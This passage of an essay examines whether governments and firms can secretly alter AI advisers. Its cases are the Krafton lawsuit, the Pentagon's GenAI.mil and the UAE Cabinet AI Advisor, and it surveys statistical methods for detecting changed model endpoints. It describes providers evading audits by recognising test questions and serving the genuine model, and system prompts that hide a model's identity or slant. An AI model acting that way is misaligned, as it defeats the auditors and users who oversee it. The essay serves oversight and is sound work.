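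The lawsuit was about the three dismissals. If Kim had taken ChatGPT's advice on a matter that didn't harm anyone able to sue over a contract, the chats would probably have stayed private whether he deleted them or not.

### What the Delaware court ordered

In its termination letters, Krafton gave one reason for firing the three men: they intended to release the game too early. During the lawsuit, Krafton dropped that reason and argued instead that Cleveland and McGuire had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three had downloaded large amounts of company data.

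Will rejected both replacement reasons on 16 March 2026. Krafton had known for months that the founders were doing less, and its finance staff had processed their salary cuts from nearly $400,000 to $100,000. Will held that the downloads were wrong but not intentionally dishonest, because the men had been trying to protect the studio's work during a takeover, had kept the data confidential, and had returned it.

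She also relied on a rule called "mend the hold", which generally bars a party that gave one reason for breaking off a contract from switching in litigation to another reason it already knew about. The rule held Krafton to the explanation in its letters, at least for anything it knew when it sent them, whereas the White House could replace its explanation for dismissing James Comey within two days in 2017.

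Will then made four main orders:

1. Krafton had to reinstate Gill as chief executive, with control over the release, and restore his access to Steam.
2. It could not use the studio's board to block him.
3. The earnout period was extended by 258 days, the length of Gill's absence, to 15 September 2026. The former shareholders could extend it by six more months.
4. Cleveland and McGuire did not get their jobs back, because they had already stepped away from running the studio and Gill's return was enough to restore its independence.

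She left damages for a later stage. Reinstatement is unusual among the cases so far. Judges in 1973 and 2025 ruled American dismissals illegal but did not return anyone to office. Krafton had agreed in the contract that a court could enforce its terms directly rather than just award money, and Will saw no good reason to excuse the company from that agreement.

Krafton said it respectfully disagreed with the ruling (Information Age, *CEO's devious ChatGPT scheme falls apart in court*). The two sides went back to court over the game's release (Parreno, 2026, *Subnautica 2 Devs Are Getting Higher Bonuses Than They Were Contractually Obligated*). The game went on to sell four million copies in early access. *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* (Holt, 2026) reported a settlement on 1 July 2026. Gill stepped down a second time, and the developers received significantly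 larger bonuses (Wilson, *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*).

Krafton ignored good advice and ended up with both the lawsuit and the damaged reputation that Park had warned of. Setting aside ChatGPT's first answer and moving on to a question it would help with had, in itself, no consequences for Kim.

### GenAI.mil and the boat strike

Hegseth launched GenAI.mil in December 2025. 404 Media's *Pete Hegseth Says the Pentagon's New Chatbot Will Make America 'More Lethal'* reported that it appeared to be a custom interface for Google's Gemini that could handle some sensitive but unclassified data. The department wanted every member of the armed forces to have it.

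GenAI.mil opened at an awkward moment for Hegseth. On 2 September American forces had attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the administration said was smuggling drugs. Two survivors clung to the wreckage for about 45 minutes before a second strike killed them, according to The Intercept's *Boat Strike Survivors Clung to Wreckage for Some 45 Minutes* (2025). The Washington Post then reported that before the attack Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everybody. *The Troubling Defense of the Second Strike* (Anderson and Orpett, 2025) argued that the administration's conduct raised serious legal concerns even if he had given no such order.

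Within days of the launch, a post on a Reddit forum for Air Force members seemed to show someone asking GenAI.mil about a hypothetical commander who ordered a missile strike on a suspected drug boat, then a second strike to kill two survivors. According to the text Futurism quotes, the assistant answered that several of these actions would clearly violate the department's policy and the laws of armed conflict. It called the order to kill the survivors "unambiguously illegal" and said a service member would have to disobey it.

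The evidence for this exchange is thin. Straight Arrow News, an American news outlet, first reported it after an anonymous military source with access to the platform pointed its reporter to the post. Crooks and Liars (2025), a left-wing blog, reprinted part of the report and kept its cautious wording that the post "appeared to show" the chatbot. *Pentagon Unveils New GenAI Platform* (Patrice, 2025), a commentary on a legal news site, treated the answer as genuine. All three articles rely on the same screenshot, so they add little to one another, and the Pentagon does not seem to have confirmed it.

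The answer is plausible, though, because the Pentagon's law of war manual uses an order to fire on shipwrecked people as its example of a clearly illegal order, and a model could easily have learned this from public documents. I would guess that the screenshot is real, but someone could have faked it in a few minutes.

The question also left out what the commander knew at the time, which a real legal adviser would have asked about. ABC News reported that a military lawyer was present when Admiral Frank Bradley authorised the second strike, and Fox News' *Did a military lawyer witness the Venezuela 'double tap' boat strike?* asked what advice the lawyer had given. A chatbot's opinion of a hypothetical strike was public within days, while the lawyer's opinion of the real one remained unknown.

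The chatbot's answer got out because so many people could use the chatbot. If only Hegseth's office had had access, whoever leaked the screenshot would have been one of a few suspects. Because the service was open to the whole department, a user could publish an embarrassing answer with much less risk, although administrators could presumably search the records for the question.

### Did anyone change the answer?

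Nobody has publicly documented a later change to the assistant's answer or instructions, but that is only weak evidence that nothing changed. The department does not publish the instructions, and outsiders can't ask GenAI.mil the question again. A service member could, but would have to post another screenshot for the public to see the answer, and a different answer might be due to chance.

Suppose an administrator had added a sentence telling the assistant not to judge whether a use of force is legal and to refer the user to a military lawyer. The department could argue, with good reason, that a pilot should not rely on a chatbot's reading of the law during an attack. The sentence would also prevent the embarrassing answer. Even someone who found it in the instructions could not tell from the wording which purpose its author had in mind.

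Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) described Gemini as the first of many programs planned for the platform. In August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok while it was removing Claude from its systems.

With three models, a user who dislikes one answer can ask another model the same question, which makes it easier to find one that agrees. Grok's owner has also had Grok's answers rewritten after objecting to them. But having three models makes it harder to interfere with just one unnoticed. If Gemini suddenly stopped answering questions about shipwrecked survivors while ChatGPT still answered them, users could see the difference. This works only if the department does not give all three models the same instructions.

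### The UAE's 32 advisers

The UAE made an AI system an advisory member of its Cabinet from January 2026. In May the Cabinet discussed a plan to use agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, in half of the government's services and operations. Ministers also defined a framework for each ministry's roles and responsibilities in the project, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*.

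On 2 September the Cabinet launched another system, the Cabinet AI Advisor. Aletihad's *AI adviser to work with ministers 24/7* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, explained the system at the meeting. It consists of 32 specialised AI advisers, which analyse the policies and laws before the Cabinet, estimate their financial, economic, social and environmental effects, and make recommendations. Ministers can use it at any hour, and Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet adopts AI advisor system* reported that they would use it inside and outside Cabinet sessions.

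The fullest official account is the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. It gives two principles for the system, that it protects the confidentiality of Cabinet business and meets national cybersecurity standards. On the matters that would tell an outsider whether anyone can quietly change the advice, officials left out nearly everything:

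- **Who can alter it.** They named no vendor, no model and no office with authority over the instructions. The framework that ministers defined in May may settle some of this, but it concerns the wider project.
- **What it records.** They did not mention logs of questions, answers or changes. Cybersecurity standards usually require a record of who used a system, so some logs probably exist.
- **Who may read the records.** They mentioned no auditor, court or parliamentary body with access, and no date on which anything would become public.

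They also did not explain how the new system relates to the AI that had held an advisory seat since January.

Some of this silence is ordinary. Cabinets in many countries keep their discussions secret so that ministers can speak freely, and publishing the instructions of a system that reads draft laws could help a foreign intelligence service. The system was also less than three months old in late November 2026, and the government may publish more. But confidentiality does not protect an adviser from ministers who dislike candid advice.

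According to the official account, the AI advisers draw their recommendations from an "approved set of inputs and sources". This is sensible, because it should keep invented figures and hostile propaganda out of Cabinet papers. It also lets whoever approves the sources alter the advice without changing the instructions, the weights or the choice of model. If a bank's forecast of slower growth kept appearing in the economic adviser's answers, an official could take that bank off the list. The adviser would then report accurately on its remaining sources, whereas a human economist who lost access to the forecast would remember that it existed.

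Having 32 advisers could make such changes harder or easier to spot. If the economic and financial advisers worked from different sources, a minister might notice that they had begun to disagree. But if all 32 share one list of sources, a single edit would affect them all at once and they would go on agreeing with each other.

The consequences could reach beyond advice. At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions with the support of agentic AI and the new advisers, to make decision-making faster and continuous. Officials wrote that this would happen "within a governed framework" but did not describe the framework.

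The ministers are best placed to notice a change in the AI adviser, since they see its answers from month to month. They can compare notes and complain to the prime minister. But they serve in a government he leads, so a minister who objected that the adviser had become too agreeable would run the same risks as any other candid human adviser.

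## Whether outsiders can detect a changed model

An outsider can test whether a service still runs the same model without seeing its instructions or weights, as long as the service answers her questions. Since 2023 researchers have run such tests on hundreds of commercial services and found signs of many unannounced changes. The tests are much weaker at showing that a model has become less candid, and they can't show why somebody changed it.

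### Asking the same questions on two dates

An outside tester asks the service a fixed set of questions, many times each, and saves the answers. Weeks or months later she repeats this with the same wording and settings. A single different reply would prove little, since answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. She therefore applies a two-sample test, which estimates how often chance alone would make the two batches differ at least this much.

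Suppose she asks a budget adviser 20 times in March and 20 times in June whether the government can afford a tax cut. Of the March answers, 16 warn of a deficit, compared with 10 in June. To see how often chance alone would produce a gap that large, she shuffles all 40 answers together, deals them at random into two piles of 20, and repeats this thousands of times. The piles differ by six or more warnings in about 10% of the shuffles, so the drop could easily be luck. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%. If she had collected 40 answers on each date and found 32 warnings and then 20, the figure would have been about 1%.

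The number of answers she needs depends mostly on the size of the change. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers with a warning on the two dates, a standard approximation for the number needed on each date is

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and wanting an 80% chance of catching a real change.

| Answers with a warning, March | Answers with a warning, June | Answers needed on each date |
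|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | about 36 |
| 80% | 70% | about 290 |
| 80% | 75% | about 1,090 |

If an edit makes a model give a warning less often, detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. Almost no one would detect an edit that removes the warning from one answer in twenty unless they used a program to ask the questions.

### The first comparisons

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered both versions labeled by date, so the researchers already knew the models were different and wanted to measure by how much. They asked each version 1,506 questions from public opinion polls. The March version of GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6% of them, and the June version on 22.1%.

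GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27% of its opinions changed between the March and June versions. To measure how much of that was randomness, each version was also run twice. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Outsiders need that baseline to judge whether 27% is a large change.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared whole answers instead of counting one feature. They took pairs of answers and counted the positions at which both had the same token, a word or piece of a word. If the model hasn't changed, an old answer should match a new one about as well as two old answers match each other. For example, if answers of 50 tokens agree at an average of 12 positions among the old answers and 12 among the new, but at only 9 between old and new, the score is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. An unchanged model would score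 close to zero. In trials on models they had altered themselves, with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected the change a median of 77% of the time.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024, each a particular model offered by a particular provider. All of them served versions of Meta's Llama, and because Meta had published the weights, the researchers could run a genuine copy for comparison. Eleven of the 31 gave answers detectably different from the genuine copy's, and no audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The providers may have had ordinary reasons, such as storing the weights less precisely to save computing costs, but only two of the nine providers had disclosed a change that could affect the answers.

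### Watching continuously

Testing a service twice is cheap, but it can change on any day, and the cost of repeated testing adds up. One project that ran a standard set of exam questions on five models four times a day ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method. Before a model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and some services report the highest few. These probabilities usually shift when anyone alters the weights, even if the words stay the same. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for the first token of each reply. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, including one on xAI's Grok 4. They found none on OpenAI's own endpoints, but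 one on OpenAI's GPT-4o as offered by Microsoft's Azure. In lab tests, the method could detect a single extra step of training. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents.

Most services don't report these probabilities, however. The researchers found them on 23% of the working endpoints at OpenRouter, a marketplace for models.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected changes using only the words the models returned. They set the models' randomness to its minimum, where a model nearly always begins its reply to a given prompt the same way, and searched for odd prompts at which two opening words were equally likely. A model alternates between two such words, and even a tiny change to its weights tends to break the tie. The test needs repeated replies because, when two words are equally likely, three replies will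 all begin with the same one a quarter of the time by chance, but ten replies will do so only about once in 500.

The researchers therefore combined five prompts per endpoint, took three replies to each prompt every day, and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. Over 23 days they found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints. Together AI's public log confirmed one of them, showing that the provider had redirected requests for a model made by the French company Mistral to a different, larger model.

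Someone who tests a model every day and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time will get about 18 false alarms a year, even if the model never changes. To address this, *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) adds up evidence across rounds in a running score, designed so that the tester can check it at any time without raising the risk of a false alarm.

### When only some questions go to another model

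OpenAI's safety router sent individual messages to a different model and then switched back. Such a partial change is harder to detect. In the tax example, suppose the new model warns in only half its answers and receives one message in five. The overall share of warnings falls from 80% to 74%, and the tester needs about 770 answers on each date instead of 36. But if the office diverts only budget questions and the tester asks about the budget, every answer she gets comes from the new model.

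She can do better by looking for answers that the original model almost never gives. Suppose the substitute gives such an answer half the time and handles one message in five. One reply in ten will then be such an answer, and 29 questions are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, built a test on this principle. They asked models for coin tosses and random digits, because models differ in which results they favor when asked to be random. For pairs of models that differed enough for the method to work, they detected a substitute 85% of the time when it handled 30% of the traffic, with false alarms below 2%. If they had sampled the substitute beforehand, they could also estimate its share of the traffic to within about four percentage points.

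A provider can make a changed model harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that recognises likely test questions and answers those with the genuine model. A provider can also stop reporting probabilities. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, because one line in the system prompt can tell it to give another company's name. Testers can hide their questions among ordinary ones, and a provider caught cheating on a test would look worse than one that had quietly updated its model. Most commercial providers probably don't try to evade tests. A government office with something to hide might, but it has simpler options.

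### A different model or a less candid one

All these tests detect differences between models, and a difference can be an improvement. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write short programs, and the share that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks that stopped it from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June programs worked, compared with 52% of the March ones.

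GPT-4 also became less likely to give opinions, a change that is harder to judge. In March it predicted that the United States would become less important in the world, but in June it replied that the question was subjective. Whether this made it a better or worse adviser depends on whether a leader thinks a chatbot should make such forecasts.

Testers can at least choose questions on the subject they are worried about. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, added a religious or political slant to a model's system prompt and checked whether it showed in the answers to five general questions. In one experiment, they prompted GPT-4o to believe a conspiracy theory but not mention it, then asked it general questions about politics. The test detected all 62 altered prompts and wrongly flagged one of 38 unaltered ones. They also rewrote Grok 4's published prompt from a conservative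 Christian viewpoint, and the test distinguished the two versions every time.

Tests for a changed model can help catch a hidden instruction, but they are almost too sensitive. Kröger and Barkett note that even spelling mistakes in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift. *You've Changed* (2025) reports that simple measures such as word counts could reveal an inserted prompt that had no visible effect on the answers. Innocent differences are also common, since honest providers choose their own randomness settings and default system prompts, usually without documenting them, as *API-TAIL* (2026) points out. A test would therefore flag an office that asked its adviser for shorter answers as well as one that asked it to stop contradicting the minister.

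To test candour itself, she needs questions with known answers. She might prepare 50 whose answers the principal would dislike and 50 equally hard ones whose answers the principal would welcome. If the adviser's score falls from 45 to 30 on the first set and stays at 44 on the second, it has probably become more agreeable. If both scores fall, it has probably just become less accurate.

Checking a model's answers against an answer key works for past inflation or the range of a missile, but much of the advice leaders want is about the future or about values. No answer key could show which of Grok's two answers on the greatest threat to civilisation was more candid. For forecasts, the tester can wait and see which version was right more often, but by then the leader has already decided.

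### Finding out why

Outsiders can't tell a deliberate change from an accident by testing a model, because both can produce the same answers. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's computing systems degraded Claude's replies and went undetected for weeks. At the worst point, they affected 16% of requests to one model. To outsiders, this would have looked much like a company secretly sending some customers to a cheaper model.

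The researchers who tracked probabilities asked several providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. These providers had no obvious duty to explain, and the probabilities can shift when either the model or the computing equipment changes.

Evidence of the intention behind a change is in edit records, emails and people's memories. Kim's plans for Krafton came out because his messages to colleagues survived, and questioning ChatGPT would not have revealed them. But hourly monitoring can often date a change to within about a day. A court or parliamentary committee could then ask, for example, who altered the system on 12 June and what the minister had complained about on the 11th. It would have much less to ask about if it only suspected that the adviser had been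 friendlier lately.

### A closed government system

The UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor answers ministers, not the public, so outsiders can't question it or even use its interface. Outside auditors of commercial services have more access, but *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that even they typically see only a fixed user interface, with no control over prompts or randomness and no access to internal logs.

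One leaked answer, like the screenshot from the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, can't show that anyone changed the system, though its contents may matter a great deal. If an AI adviser normally warns about the deficit 80% of the time, it will leave the warning out of one answer in five, on average, even if nobody has changed it.

Outsiders also have no earlier version to compare against. Gao and colleagues could check providers against Meta's published weights, but nobody outside a government has a reference copy of its adviser, with its instructions and approved sources. Outsiders who began testing today would learn only about changes made from now on.

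Even ministers with full access would struggle to detect a changed model, because the system may give each of them different answers for good reasons. It may know a minister's department, remember earlier conversations, and draw on documents that only that minister is cleared to read. If the finance minister gets a gloomy answer and the tourism minister a cheerful one, the system may be adapting to their jobs, or somebody may have changed it to protect the tourism minister from bad news. An adviser that reads new economic data every month should also give different answers in June than in March.

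### Running the old adviser again

An insider with a saved copy of the adviser can solve most of these problems. She needs the old weights, system prompt and settings, and the documents the system was using at the time. She can then put the same question to the old and new versions as often as she likes, with the same documents and user profile, so that the versions differ only in what somebody changed.

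She can also change one part at a time. Suppose the old adviser warns about the deficit in 80% of its answers and the new one in 50%. If the old model with the new system prompt still warns 79% of the time, the new prompt probably didn't cause the drop, and she should look at the retraining. The New York Times used this method with Grok's published prompts.

A saved copy can also reduce the number of answers she needs. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts tests that compare overall patterns of answers with tests that give the service and the trusted copy the same random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. Two copies of one model with the same seed should choose nearly the same words, so regular disagreement shows up after fewer answers.

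The insider usually works for the principal, who can forbid the test or have the old copy of the model deleted. If the vendor holds the weights, the office may not have a copy.

Still, nobody can do this with a dismissed person. Mike Collins was dismissed from the National Intelligence Council after the Venezuela memo. A senator could not ask him the same question 290 times and count the warnings. She could ask him what he would have written about the next question, but he would answer with hindsight, without the classified reports, and knowing what had happened to him.

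On the other hand, Collins may remember who wanted the memo rewritten, and he can testify about it. A saved model can reproduce its earlier advice, but it has no record of being replaced or of who replaced it.

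## Dismissed auditors: a rule that forces an explanation

An outsider has to suspect that an adviser was changed before she can compare its old answers with its new ones. American law solves this problem for one kind of human adviser, the accounting firm that audits a listed company. A company that changes its auditor has to announce it within days, disclose any recent disagreements with the former auditor and publish that auditor's reply.

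Auditors risk dismissal for candour, much as ministers do. The company chooses and pays them, and an unfavourable opinion on its accounts can lower its share price, make it harder to raise money and reduce executives' pay. Managers may therefore look for a firm that will give a more favourable opinion, a practice accountants call opinion shopping. One difference is that auditors write their opinions for investors as well as for the people who hired them.

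### What the company has to file

The company must report the change within four business days under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, which it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. Anyone can read the form online. The law firm Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* warns that there are no exceptions, and that mentioning the change in the annual report isn't enough.

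A regulation called Item 304 sets out what the company must disclose:

- whether the auditor resigned, declined to continue or lost the job, and on what date
- whether either of its last two annual opinions was unfavourable
- whether the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts, approved the change
- any disagreement in the last two financial years, or since, that was serious enough for the auditor to have mentioned it in its report if the company had not satisfied it

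The regulation counts a difference of opinion as a disagreement even if nobody argued about it or the two sides later settled it.

The company must report its disagreements with the auditor whether or not they had anything to do with the dismissal, but it doesn't have to say why it changed auditors. This may work better than asking for a motive. Nobody could check whether Netanyahu had really lost trust in Gallant, but a disagreement over how to record a payment leaves emails and working papers behind.

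The company must also show the former auditor what it has written and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees. If the letter isn't ready in time, the company has ten business days after its first filing to add it, according to *Item 4.01 Content Requirements of SEC Form 8-K Filings*. An auditor can decline to write one, but SEC staff expect the company to disclose that. If a dismissed auditor stays on to finish the year's audit, the company has to file again when the auditor leaves and report any disagreements up to that day, as Debevoise's *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026) explains.

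Item 304 also covers opinion shopping. If the company asked the new firm, before hiring it, how to account for a particular transaction or what audit opinion it might give, the company must disclose the firm's answer.

### Overstock and Grant Thornton

In the autumn of 2009 the SEC was questioning the accounts of Overstock.com, an online retailer. One item in question was $785,000 that Overstock had overpaid a business partner in 2008, recovered in early 2009 and counted towards its results for the first quarter of 2009. Its auditor, Grant Thornton, concluded that this accounting was wrong. On 13 November it advised Overstock to warn investors not to rely on its accounts for the first two quarters of 2009. Overstock dismissed Grant Thornton within a week.

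Sequence Inc. (2009), the blog of a forensic accountant who was very hostile to Overstock, reprinted much of the company's 8-K. Overstock wrote that Grant Thornton had agreed with its treatment of the $785,000 and then "revised its earlier position". It defended the treatment by saying that it couldn't be sure of getting the money back until it received it, and said that its previous auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, still agreed with the treatment. An investor who read only Overstock's account would have concluded that Grant Thornton had changed its mind for no good reason.

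In its reply, dated 20 November, Grant Thornton (2009) disputed parts of Overstock's account. It said it had learned of the overpayment only in October, and had reached its view after seeing more documents and talking to the previous auditor. It said it had never audited Overstock's accounts, only reviewed quarterly ones, which involves far less checking. It had also taken no position on whether the company should restate its 2008 accounts. It disclosed that other items that could materially affect the 2009 figures were still unresolved when Overstock dismissed it.

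Overstock's chief executive, Patrick Byrne, attacked Grant Thornton in two press releases, and the company hired KPMG instead, according to Accounting Today's *Overstock hires new auditor, disses previous one*. But at the end of January 2010, Overstock admitted that it would have to restate its quarterly results from the start of 2008 to the third quarter of 2009. Its chief financial officer had resigned nine days earlier, according to The Big Picture's *Overstock.com to Restate Earnings* (2010). Some of the errors involved payments to business partners. So Grant Thornton had been right that investors shouldn't rely on the 2009 accounts, whoever was right about the $785,000.

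Grant Thornton still lost the job, and Overstock still found another large firm, but the rule gave investors the auditor's account alongside the company's about ten weeks before the company conceded. Mike Collins had no comparable right of reply when Gabbard's office accused him of politicising intelligence.

Investors can also act on these disclosures. In 2024 the accounting firm EY resigned as auditor of the server maker Super Micro Computer, after questioning whether the company showed a commitment to "integrity and ethical values". The company had to disclose this, and its shares fell by 33%, according to the Associated Press article *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*. EY left by choice, but a chief executive thinking of dismissing a critical auditor would have noticed the fall in the share price.

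### Whether companies still shop for opinions

For years American researchers thought that opinion shopping didn't work, because they compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first one and found little improvement. *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000), a study of British companies, used the comparison that matters to a manager, between the new auditor's opinion and the one he would have received that year if he had kept the old firm.

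Suppose a company in decline received a clean opinion last year. This year it has a 60% chance of an unfavourable one if it keeps its auditor and a 40% chance if it changes. Changing cuts the risk by a third, but a before-and-after comparison would suggest that it was useless, because the company is still more likely to get an unfavourable opinion than it was last year.

Lennox's method has three steps:

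1. Using companies that kept their auditor as well as companies that changed, estimate how the chance of an unfavourable opinion depends on last year's opinion, on profits, debts and size, and on whether the company changed auditors.
2. Calculate that chance twice for every company, once as if it had kept its auditor and once as if it had changed.
3. Test whether companies changed auditors more often when changing gave them the better odds.

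They did, and the relationship was highly statistically significant. British companies then didn't have to notify the London Stock Exchange when they changed auditors, so the result might have been due to the lack of a disclosure rule.

Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, then applied the method to the United States, where the rule was in force. His data covered 828 dismissals and 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor, from 1996 to 1998. He estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of the dismissals, or about 140. These came later in the reporting period than the other dismissals. The companies may have been waiting to see what the old auditor would decide, searching for a compliant firm, or leaving the new one less time to find problems.

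So the rule doesn't prevent opinion shopping, though it may reduce it. Nobody knows how many American companies would have shopped for opinions without the rule, and there is no British figure to compare with the 17%.

Later studies mostly agree that opinion shopping continues. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* describes research on more than 11,000 distressed American companies from 2004 to 2012, after Congress had tightened the auditing laws. CFO magazine reported on what appears to be the same research. Most of the companies had shopped, and those that did were less likely to receive a warning that they might not survive and more likely to publish misstated accounts. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Lenient Auditors?* found that companies that changed auditors and then revised their accounting estimates in ways that raised profits were more likely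 to have to correct their earnings later, and their shares did worse. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found successful shopping between audit firms in Spain, but not between partners of the same firm.

Some opinion shopping may be harmless. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) looked at American companies that moved from one office of their audit firm to another. The companies avoided warnings this way, but they tended to be in little danger of bankruptcy and to choose offices that rarely gave false warnings. They also reported better-quality earnings afterwards. Some were presumably leaving a mistaken auditor, and a principal may want to replace an AI adviser for the same reason.

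A move between offices doesn't require an 8-K, because the audit firm stays the same. The filings that companies do make can also be uninformative. In March 2026 the payments company Sezzle dismissed its auditor, Baker Tilly, which had found Sezzle's financial controls ineffective, and reported no disagreements, according to Reuters' *Sezzle dismisses auditor Baker Tilly, appoints PwC for 2026* (2026). That may be true, since Sezzle disclosed the weakness itself, but a reader can't tell whether the finding contributed to the dismissal.

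An auditor that "resigned" may have been asked to leave. KPMG resigned as auditor of the Canadian recruitment firm Caldwell Partners in January 2026 at the company's request. The company disclosed the request, and its *Caldwell Announces Change in Auditors* (2026) attributes the change to a review it carries out about every five years. As a safeguard in Canadian practice, both the old and the new auditor wrote to the regulators to confirm the company's account.

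### A notice for a changed AI adviser

Most of the auditor rule has a fairly direct equivalent for an AI adviser.

| The auditor rule | An equivalent for an AI adviser |
|---|---|
| A filing within four business days | A dated notice of any change to the instructions, weights, model or approved sources |
| Disagreements over the past two years | The answers that the principal or his staff disputed in that time |
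| The new auditor's advice before the company hired it | The results of trials with other prompts or models |
| The former auditor's letter | The old version's answers to a fixed set of questions, next to the new version's |
| The SEC and investors | An independent reader whom the principal can't remove |

The row about trials matters more for AI than for auditors. A company might approach two or three accounting firms, but an office can try 50 versions of a prompt in an afternoon and keep the one that agrees with the minister most often. If the notice covered only the chosen version, nobody outside the office would learn about the other 49.

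The notice should also include a reason. A reader can check "to make answers shorter" by comparing the old and new answers. If the new answers are the same length but no longer mention the deficit, she knows what to ask about. A reason such as "to improve quality" would be as hard to test as a loss of trust.

The old version's answers can replace only part of the auditor's letter. Grant Thornton corrected both Overstock's accounting and its story about who had known what, and when. A saved model can't correct that kind of story, so the notice would also need the name of the person who approved the edit and a log that this person can't alter.

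The independent reader should choose the questions and keep them secret. Otherwise the office could add an instruction to answer those particular questions frankly. She also needs the old version to still work, so the rule would have to forbid the office from deleting it for some period, perhaps the same two years.

She will need protection herself. Lennox found that audit committees were more likely to disapprove of dismissals motivated by opinion shopping, but that independent members were then more likely to leave those committees. Either managers pushed them out or they resigned to avoid being associated with the decision, and in both cases the committee was weaker the next time. The mass dismissal of inspectors general in January 2025 suggests that they would be vulnerable in this job too.

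### Would current rules require one?

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed record-keeping duties. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Act lists mainly by use, such as hiring, credit, welfare benefits, policing and the courts. Makers of these systems must build in automatic event logging. They must also keep technical documents, including a description of relevant changes, for ten years and show them to national authorities on request. Organisations that use the systems must keep the logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties for the listed uses until December 2027.

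General policy advice to a minister isn't on the list, and the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Even a high-risk system needs a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", roughly a change its maker hadn't planned for that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. Vendors of general-purpose models must document those models for the EU's AI Office, but this doesn't cover instructions that a customer writes. A ministry that told its AI adviser to stop contradicting the minister would therefore normally not have to report the change to anyone.

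American federal guidance concentrates on vendors. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to require AI vendors, by contract, to notify them before adding new AI features or components. A vendor could argue that a reworded base prompt is neither. An executive order of July 2025 addresses the problem more directly. It tells agencies not to buy language models whose developers deliberately built in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor can show that it complies by disclosing its system prompt.

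In both cases the customer receives the information. If the agency itself edits the prompt, it has no general duty to tell anyone outside. Agencies publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI, but it doesn't list prompt edits, and the guidance on buying and using AI excludes national security systems.

**Public-records law** lets outsiders ask about a change, though it doesn't require anyone to report one. On 14 January 2025 someone asked the British government for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, who had said publicly that he used it in his work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused on 11 February, according to its *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). A narrower request that same day asked only for exchanges in his capacity as secretary of state. The department released the prompts and answers on 11 March, according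 to its *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025).

Chris Stokel-Walker, a journalist at New Scientist, made the requests. The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* explains that he succeeded where others had failed because a chatbot's answer is new information. A search doesn't produce new information, so ministers' search histories stay private. London Freelance Branch's *What’s been advising government on ‘AI’ policy?* concluded that a chat with a machine now counts like an email exchange with a person. The answers were fairly bland, including one about why small businesses might hesitate to use AI.

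The release covered what Kyle typed and what ChatGPT answered, so it would not have revealed a change to OpenAI's instructions. If a department had its own chatbot, a requester could ask for its system prompt and the dates of every edit. Officials could refuse for reasons such as national security or the need to develop policy in private, but they would have to state their reason, and the requester could appeal. However, the requester would first have to think to ask. American law is more restrictive for presidents, whose records the public can't request until five years after they leave office.

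The Kyle case also seems to have changed little elsewhere. A month after the release, the Scottish Government (2025) told another requester that it had issued no guidance to officials or ministers about ChatGPT since the story appeared.

### Secrecy, too many notices and urgent repairs

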